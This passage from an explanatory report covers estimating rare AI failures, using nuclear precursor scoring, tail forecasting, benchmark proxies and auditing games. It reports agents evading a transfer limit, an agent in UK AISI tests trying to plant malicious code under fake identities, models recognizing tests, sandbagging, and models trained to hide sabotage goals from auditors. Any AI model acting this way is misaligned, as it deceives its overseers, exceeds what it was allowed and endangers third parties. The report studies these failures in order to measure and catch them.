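| 100% | 14% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 62% |
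| 0% | no limit |

Even a terrible biological attack would almost certainly leave people to record it, so for most of the disasters that company policies address, the dispute over the shadow changes the limit by a percentage point or less. The dispute matters a great deal for extinction, but even if the shadow argument is wrong, the limit only comes back down to 14% per generation. That figure also assumes that the 20 generations were independent trials of the same risk.

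## Estimating rare failures from more common events

A disaster that has never happened usually requires several things to go wrong, and some of those happen often enough for engineers to count. Engineers therefore break the path to the disaster into steps, measure how often each step occurs, and combine the results. This can produce a much tighter estimate than they could get from a record without failures, but only if they combine the steps correctly.

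An event tree is a diagram of such a path. It starts with an event that could lead to harm and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier holds. Suppose someone asks an AI model for help with a biological weapon. The model should refuse, and if it doesn't, a separate classifier should block the answer. Each barrier fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, then out of 10,000 such requests the model will answer 100, and the classifier will miss one of those answers:

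0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A developer can measure each barrier's failure rate with about 1,000 requests, but would need about 30,000 requests without a failure to confirm the combined rate directly.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a request in a language that was rare in the training data of both the model and the classifier. That cause arises once in 1,000 requests. The other failures, nine in 1,000 for each barrier, are still independent:

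0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or roughly 1 in 1,000

The risk is about ten times higher, although each barrier on its own performs as well as before. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all three fail on one request in 1,000, whereas three independent barriers would let through one in a million.

Developers can look for a shared cause by testing the classifier on answers that have already got past the model. If the barriers are independent, the classifier will miss about one in 100 of these answers. In this example, it would miss about 11 in 100.

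Shared causes have defeated real safety systems. The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two breakers, either of which could shut down the reactor automatically. In February 1983 both failed to open, and within days both failed again. Each time, the same kind of part had jammed in both breakers, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

### Scoring close calls at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the Salem failure as a serious precursor. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to an accident without reaching it. In 1975 a government study used event trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and in 1978 a review group recommended analyzing real events the same way. Coyne (2024) explains in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* that one reason for the recommendation was doubt about whether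 the study had included every path to an accident. The NRC began its precursor program in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The program starts with the reports that plant operators must file when certain things go wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), there were 165 such reports in 2024. Reviewers discarded 141 and analyzed the other 24, finding nine precursors among them. A tenth came from an inspection.

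To score an event, an analyst marks the failed equipment as unavailable in a computer model of the plant and recalculates the chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of score. For an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the chance that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was only out of order, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over the time it was out. An event usually counts as a precursor with a score of at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor with a score of at least one in 1,000.

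These scores don't simply follow how alarming an event looked. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put it out. The event scored six in a million, which was too low to count as a precursor because a higher threshold applied to that kind of event at that plant. At the FitzPatrick plant in New York, a failed gasket put a backup generator out of action for 195 days. That event scored between one and ten in a million, which was high enough to count as a precursor.

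A score depends on both the event and the analyst's risk model. In the two-barrier example, an answer that got past the AI model would score 1 in 100 if the analyst assumed the barriers fail independently, but about 1 in 10 if the analyst knew about the shared cause.

The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72, so a count of precursors is a poor measure of safety. The NRC also takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management works, but ten years is a short time to detect a trend when two events account for most of the risk.

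The evidence is stronger over a longer period. The NRC's list has more than 40 significant precursors from 1973 through 1989 and only four from 1990 through 2024, the latest in 2002. Changes in the risk models over that time complicate the comparison, but a fall that large suggests that American reactors became safer, which regulators could not have learned by counting meltdowns.

Precursors can also warn of a particular accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event that the NRC later gave a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The right warning is easier to pick out after the accident, though, and in 1977 nobody was scoring such events systematically.

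### When small accidents mislead

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. This ratio became known as the accident pyramid. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

Estimating the risk of large accidents from the rate of small ones works only if both have the same causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which poured out of a vent stack and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board found that injury rates had been improving before the explosion and that BP executives had taken this as a sign that safety was improving. But injury rates mostly reflect falls,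 cuts and similar accidents. A refinery can prevent those with handrails and gloves while its instruments and procedures for handling flammable liquids deteriorate.

Investigators also found more relevant small events at Texas City. The same stack system had released flammable material at least eight times before without causing a disaster. An analyst using the NRC's approach would have asked how likely each release was to ignite and who would have been nearby. People tend to misread near misses like these as signs of safety, which is one reason to score them by a fixed procedure.

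AI companies can make BP's mistake too. A company that halves the number of rude or inaccurate answers may not have reduced the chance that its model will help with a weapon. An answer that gets past the model's refusal training and is stopped only by a classifier is much better evidence about that danger, because the harm could occur if the classifier also failed.

### Extrapolating from tests of a model

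A developer may test a model on a thousand dangerous requests before release, but users will send it billions of requests of all kinds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate from a small test what will happen at a larger scale.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a request would succeed, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it worked once. Developers can estimate this probability even when every answer in the test was harmless.

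The greatest danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these will go in a larger set, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. If the upper end of the distribution has a common form known as a Gumbel tail, then approximately:

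−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest-scoring requests in the test, then use the formula for a larger n. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 works one time in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. With this tenfold increase in requests, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will work about one time in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one time in 60.

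Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less work than generating and checking thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

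Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of that size made little practical difference, but a developer could not always count on that. A smaller and more realistic experiment checked whole answers for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time.

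The method also assumes that the requests in the test resemble those that users will send. Attackers change their requests when they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a forecast from a thousand requests to a billion spans a millionfold increase. The method is a good way to find out that a model is more dangerous than its clean test results suggest, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

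The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has tried to estimate rare failures without relying on dangerous requests. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about failures so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could fail this rarely during testing. But it might occasionally mistake a test for real use, and an estimate of how often it does so could distinguish it from a safe model.

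Researchers can estimate how often a neural network will produce a catastrophic output, even if nobody has ever seen one, by studying the numbers inside the network. The network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. Researchers start with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and work out approximately how the activations will vary in the first layer, then in the next, and so on to the output. In the simplest version, they describe each layer with a multivariate bell curve, which records each activation's average and how the activations vary together. They then calculate the estimate from their description of the last layer.

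In one illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active one time in 100. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10^(−40), effectively zero, but it assumes that the features are independent, as the event tree did with its barriers. If some unusual input activated all 20 features once in a million times, the true risk would be at least one in a million. When the Alignment Research Center described this work, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique in which researchers sample dangerous inputs more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. The center also did not know how to build the catastrophe detector that the approach requires. The approach is still a research idea, and no company could yet base a release decision on it.

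### Attempts and completed harm

An evaluator who counts only completed harm will miss harmful actions that an AI agent attempts with its software tools but fails to complete. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured both attempted and completed harm in a simulated bank. The agents could transfer money but were told not to send more than $1,000 at a time or split a larger payment to get around the limit. One version of the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers, while the other recorded them and let them through.

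When the task required some arithmetic first, agents running Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the version that blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases in the version that let them through. The same model, given the same prompts but no tools, never proposed breaking the rules.

The two figures come from different versions of the bank, and the version with 41% blocked nothing, so they don't show that the block stopped half of the attempts. The agents also behaved differently in the two versions. In one example, the agent tried to send $2,000 at once in the version that blocked the transfer, but sent two payments of $1,000 in the version that did not. Yu and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, on five kinds of prompt, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages. Counting attempts separately from completed harm is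 still useful. In the bank that blocked every forbidden transfer, an evaluator who counted only completed harm would have found none, even though the agents kept trying to break the rules.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring models' hacking ability, with access to the open internet and the developers' usual filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found that the actions caused no harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being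 vigilant.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This percentage is not a reliable estimate of the model's failure rate, partly because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. Some runs also had a faulty task description that made the problem look impossible to solve by permitted means.

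To score the incident as the NRC would, evaluators would need to estimate how likely it was to end in serious harm, given what the agent had already done. That probability depends mostly on how often human reviewers approve malicious code when someone pressures them, and on how many people would then have installed it. Researchers could measure the approval rate in an experiment with volunteers. For now, evaluators have nothing like the NRC's 67 plant models, so they can describe how close an AI incident came to disaster but can't reliably quantify it.

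They could still estimate how often the dangerous step occurs by putting a model back into the same situation many times. The estimate would be too low if the model behaved better because it recognized the replay as a test. Knowing what led to the step also helps. In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 tried to plant the malicious code.

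AISI also began looking for incidents it had missed, and has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This resembles the NRC's first step of screening every report, but nuclear regulators depend on operators to notice and report a failure. An AI tester has the advantage of being able to search a complete record of what the agent did.

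### Risk models for AI

A full risk model would connect such measurements to the harm people care about. In 2025 the research organization SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps from a public catalog of hackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

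Benchmarks measure how well an AI model performs on hacking tasks. Human experts, and language models prompted to answer as experts would, then estimate what a given score means for real attacks. A simulation repeatedly samples from the range of estimates for each step and combines the samples into a range for the total harm. Only the benchmark scores are measurements of AI systems. The link from a score to a successful attack is expert judgment, and the final figure can't be more reliable than that judgment. The main benefit of this kind of risk model is that critics can see which judgment affects the result most and replace it when better evidence arrives.

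Larger catastrophes offer even less to measure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace paths from an initial failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They assign no probabilities, and they argue that each step needs its own evidence, because showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. They also warn that failures may become correlated if important institutions rely on the same AI models. Omitting probabilities seems right, because nobody has counted how often societies recover from an AI catastrophe, and a number for that step would make the result look more precise than it is.

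### When the model behind the estimate is wrong

Suppose a careful report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

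In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. Almost all of the total probability comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have made serious mistakes even when lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons, but it reached 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium,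 the equivalent of a missing branch in an event tree. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk holds for an estimate near 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. A better objection is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is usually the hardest number to estimate. Their figure of one in a million is only an illustration, but it is enough to show that nobody should take the one in a billion at face value.

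The same reasoning applies to the figure of 10^(−40) for 20 independent features. If there is a one in 100 chance that the features are not independent, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is one in 100,000. Calculating the 10^(−40) more precisely would not change this. A separate argument for safety would lower this estimate if the same mistake could not undermine both arguments.

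Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk model against smaller and more common events. A developer who assumes that the two barriers are independent is predicting that the classifier will miss about 1 in 100 of the answers that get past the AI model. If it misses 11 in 100, the developer learns before anyone is hurt that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is wrong.

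## Using benchmarks and planted faults in place of real outcomes

A precursor is useful because an analyst can trace the steps that would lead from it to an accident. Most measurements of AI models can't be traced to harm in this way. For example, a developer reports that a model refused 98% of the harmful requests in a test, and readers take this to mean that the model will do little harm. The refusal rate is a proxy, something that can be measured now and is used in place of the outcome that matters. Forecasts and expert grades of company policies are also proxies. The most common proxies in AI safety are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

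### The heart-drug trial

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the irregular beats and therefore seemed likely to prevent deaths, but according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, nobody knew whether they did.

The trial's researchers chose patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave each of them either a drug or a placebo. So, as measured by the proxy, the drugs had already worked in every patient. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). The drugs even increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms, with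 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Lauer (2018), in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, writes that cardiologists remember where they were when they heard the news.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard for proxies that same year. If researchers test whether a treatment changes the proxy, that test should also be a valid test of whether the treatment changes the real outcome. For this to hold, the proxy must carry the treatment's whole effect. In the heart trial, that would mean:

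risk of death, given a patient's irregular beats and treatment = risk of death, given the irregular beats alone

A proxy must predict the outcome, and the number of irregular heartbeats did predict death. But it failed a stricter condition, which is that once you know how many irregular beats a patient has, finding out whether the patient took the drug should not improve your estimate of their risk of death. If the drugs had affected survival only through irregular beats, deaths should have fallen, so the drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that the count of beats did not capture.

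Researchers can check Prentice's condition only if they have data on the real outcome. By the time they have counted enough deaths to validate a proxy for one drug, they no longer need it for that drug, and they still don't know whether it will work for the next one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, which gives guidance to trial designers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

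A proxy that fails in one case won't necessarily fail in others. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guideline writers went too far after the trial when they warned against related drugs and against treating patients with other heart conditions, because they had no data on those drugs or patients.

For an AI company, the treatment might be a new kind of safety training, the proxy a refusal score, and the outcome harm to people. By Prentice's standard, the score is valid only if two models with the same score are equally dangerous, however their developers trained them. This could easily be false. One company might train its model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, while another trains its model only to refuse requests worded like those in the benchmark. Both models could get the same score, but the second would be easier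 to misuse. Unlike the cardiologists, AI developers can't check this by running a trial that counts catastrophes.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found three main limitations. The first is narrow coverage of risks. In 170 of the benchmarks (81%), the designers chose in advance which risks to look for and how to trigger them, for example with a fixed list of prompts to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already understood. Only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated, such as the herd behavior that can emerge when several AI agents interact.

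Most benchmarks also take little account of how bad a failure would be. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a reader can't tell from a 2% failure rate whether the failures were insults or instructions for making a poison. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the designers of just 14 justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or similar grounds.

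The last problem is that benchmark scores often measure harm only indirectly, through several steps. For example, a program might classify an answer as a refusal because it contains an apologetic phrase, and developers might then treat refusals as evidence of safety. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real requests that are of the same kind:

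calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, about five requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. At these rates, the model would give a harmful answer about self-harm about 11 times in a million requests, and a hateful or toxic answer about 69 times. Hateful or toxic answers would be about six times as common as harmful answers about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

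This improves on the raw score, but it assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the ones in the test. It also leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues recommend measuring separately. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that a ranking by frequency alone would put them near the bottom.

Many benchmarks ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give an example in which a model reads, in a few lines of text, that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. The model then has to say whether it would. An agent working at the company would have to find this news among emails, lunch plans and fire-safety documents, and think of copying itself without a prompt. It would also act over many steps, using software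 tools and seeing the results of each step before choosing the next.

To infer an agent's safety from such answers, an evaluator must assume that the answers predict the agent's behavior, and that its behavior in a few situations predicts its behavior in the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly question the first assumption. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open, but the simulated bank in the previous section supports them, because Llama 3.1 tried to break the bank's rules only when it had tools.

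An older criticism is that safety scores may really measure general ability. In 2024, *Safetywashing* compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined score for their general capability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models also scored better on safety, so a company could present general capability gains as progress on safety. Such a score can still be accurate, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes, but it is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement.

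More recent work has found that a model's safety score can also rise because the model has learned about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on invented documents about how safety evaluations work. After this training, the models scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned that they might be in a test. Prentice's condition rules out this kind of side effect, in which training improves the score without necessarily changing how the models behave in use.

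### Why good test results can mislead

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, gave four reasons why AI systems might look safe in tests and still be dangerous. He named one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping. Suppose a developer changes how it trains a model, then catches it deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deception, or learned to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice.

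Another reason is that an AI system with aims of its own might behave well only while its developers can modify it or shut it down. Nobody can safely test what it would do once they no longer could.

Karnofsky's other two reasons concern systems that don't exist yet. Studying today's models to learn about more humanlike ones is like studying mice to learn about human medicine, and preparing for systems far beyond human ability is like preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. When he wrote this, researchers had few examples of AI systems that deceived and manipulated people. They now have better ones, such as the agent that used fake identities in AISI's tests, so they can study some of this behavior directly, but they still have to guess how far the results apply to more capable systems.

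The Armstrong and Lear problems are worse if a model can tell when it is in a test, and researchers can measure that.

### Models that recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether an end user would use the output or an evaluator would score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

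All the models did clearly better than chance, but their ranking is less certain. The real conversations came from several companies' models, and every judge found those written by Claude models more lifelike. The model that wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores Li and colleagues examined, and they adjusted for this where they could. They also tested models older than today's best, and measured only whether a model could recognize a test when asked.

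Models don't always mention that they suspect a test, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often they suspect one. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which models that don't reason in writing before answering mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, but their behavior did not clearly show that they were unaware of being tested.

Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioral tests. The model mentioned its suspicion in only about 4% of the turns where the activations clearly showed it. Another 9% of all turns were unclear. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, with other evidence, it could still understand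 the model's behavior reasonably well.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found little effect from inserting similar reasoning into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that recognition could even make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it believes that nothing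 in a simulation has consequences.

These results make it harder to interpret an improvement in safety scores, though they don't show that the scores are generally inflated. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Sonnet 5 also produced statements that it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Some of the improvement could be due to Sonnet 5 recognizing tests, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

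Suppose a dangerous model never misbehaves in situations it recognizes as tests, but misbehaves in 5% of all others. If it recognizes none of 100 test scenarios, the developer has a 99% chance of catching it misbehaving at least once. The chance is still 94% if it recognizes 45 of them, but falls to 40% if it recognizes 90. An evaluator who began with even odds that the model was safe, and then saw no misbehavior in the 100 scenarios, should be about 99% confident that it is safe if it could recognize none of them, 94% if it could recognize 45, and only 63% if it could recognize 90.

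A test is therefore still quite useful if the model recognizes only some of its scenarios, provided that those scenarios are a random selection. They may not be random, because a scenario that gives a model an obvious chance to sabotage its developer is probably one of the easiest to identify as a test, and also one of the few in which a dangerous model would act. If a model recognized exactly those scenarios, a clean result would be no evidence that it is safe.

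One partial remedy is to report whether the model recognized the test alongside the safety result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of four models in which researchers confirmed no sabotage of safety research, and it reports how often the models mentioned testing. Such reports may become less informative if, as Apollo Research (2026) expects, more capable models are better at concealing that they recognize a test.

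Real incidents can outweigh good scores. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty from recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Planting faults with a known answer

When testers find no faults, there may be none, or the testers may have missed some. Software engineers can distinguish these possibilities by planting faults in a program, which is called error seeding. The testers look for the planted faults and the program's own faults at the same time, without knowing where the planted ones are.

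Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with six native faults, meaning faults that were already in the program. The testers found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the native ones, then:

native faults = 6 × 20 / 15 = 8

Two native faults probably remain, but this estimate is rough because so few faults were planted. Finding 15 of the 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of native faults between about seven and 12. Allowing for luck in finding the native faults would widen that range.

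A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not correct the estimate if native faults were harder to find than planted ones. If the testers were only half as likely to find a native fault as a planted one, there would be about 16 native faults, and ten would remain undetected. Engineers tend to plant the kinds of faults they can think of, which often excludes the kinds that survive in a finished program.

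### Auditing games

AI researchers plant faults in models instead of programs. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or bad habit, and another team tries to discover it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever the automated graders used in AI training would score highly, and to keep this goal secret. Three of four human teams discovered the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

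People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with access to the model's training data and internal activations found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

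Models may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to hide what they can do. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in this game could not identify the sandbagging models just by talking to them.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two others without this training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to examine the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

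The human auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs. Coin flips would get all five right about 3% of the time. The AI agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

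These saboteurs were easier to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide. In one transcript, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But the untampered models made the auditor's task harder, because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released models and so produced more false leads. The game shows that an audit with a human in it can catch a model that makes little effort to conceal sabotage. It is much weaker evidence that such an audit would catch a model that recognizes the audit and waits until it is over.

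Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of targets. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and planted each in four models. Two of the four learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

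The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58% by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, where its output could reveal things it had learned to hide as an assistant. Tools that examine the model's activations helped less. One meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have.

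The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

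This is a serious problem for error seeding because the estimate depends on how hard natural faults are to find. If auditors found six natural faults in a set of models, the estimated total would range from about 12, assuming natural faults are as easy to find as the easiest group of planted faults, to about 27, assuming they are as hard to find as the hardest group. Nobody knows which group natural faults resemble more, or whether they are harder to find than either. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find because narrow training leaves traces that auditing tools can detect.

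The success rate also determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If the audit would find such a goal 75% of the time, as the human teams did, a clean result should lower the evaluator's estimate to about 2.7%. At the AI agents' combined rate of 42%, the estimate should fall only to 6%, and at the single agent's rate of 13%, only to 8.8%. All three estimates are too low if real hidden goals are harder to find than planted ones.

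### Audit scores as a measure of progress

Sam Marks, who worked on several of these games at Anthropic, wants researchers to use them to measure progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he argues that alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. Engineers who make AI systems run faster can measure the speed, but an alignment researcher may finish a project and learn only whether other people liked the paper. The field therefore relies on the opinions of a few prominent researchers, who disagree with one another. Marks proposes that people who develop auditing methods aim to raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of models. They could test a new tool by giving it to an auditor and seeing whether it helps.

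One critic replied that the most important scientific advances create new concepts, which an existing metric can't measure. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a metric to improve, they would probably have chosen the wrong one and missed much of what came later. The critic would rather junior researchers be unsure what to work on than confidently pursue a bad proxy.

Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but thinks this is a reason to choose metrics carefully, and that critics should explain what is wrong with this one. He also argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Another commenter defends him, arguing that alignment is largely an engineering problem. If only the leading researchers can judge whether work is good, the field can't grow much beyond them.

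Other critics objected to this particular metric. One critic would hesitate to trust a model that passed an audit, even if the audit always found planted problems, because a dangerous model might exploit whatever the auditors failed to look for. Another pointed out that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well. Researchers trying to raise the score would therefore improve methods that could fail against a model that keeps secrets well.

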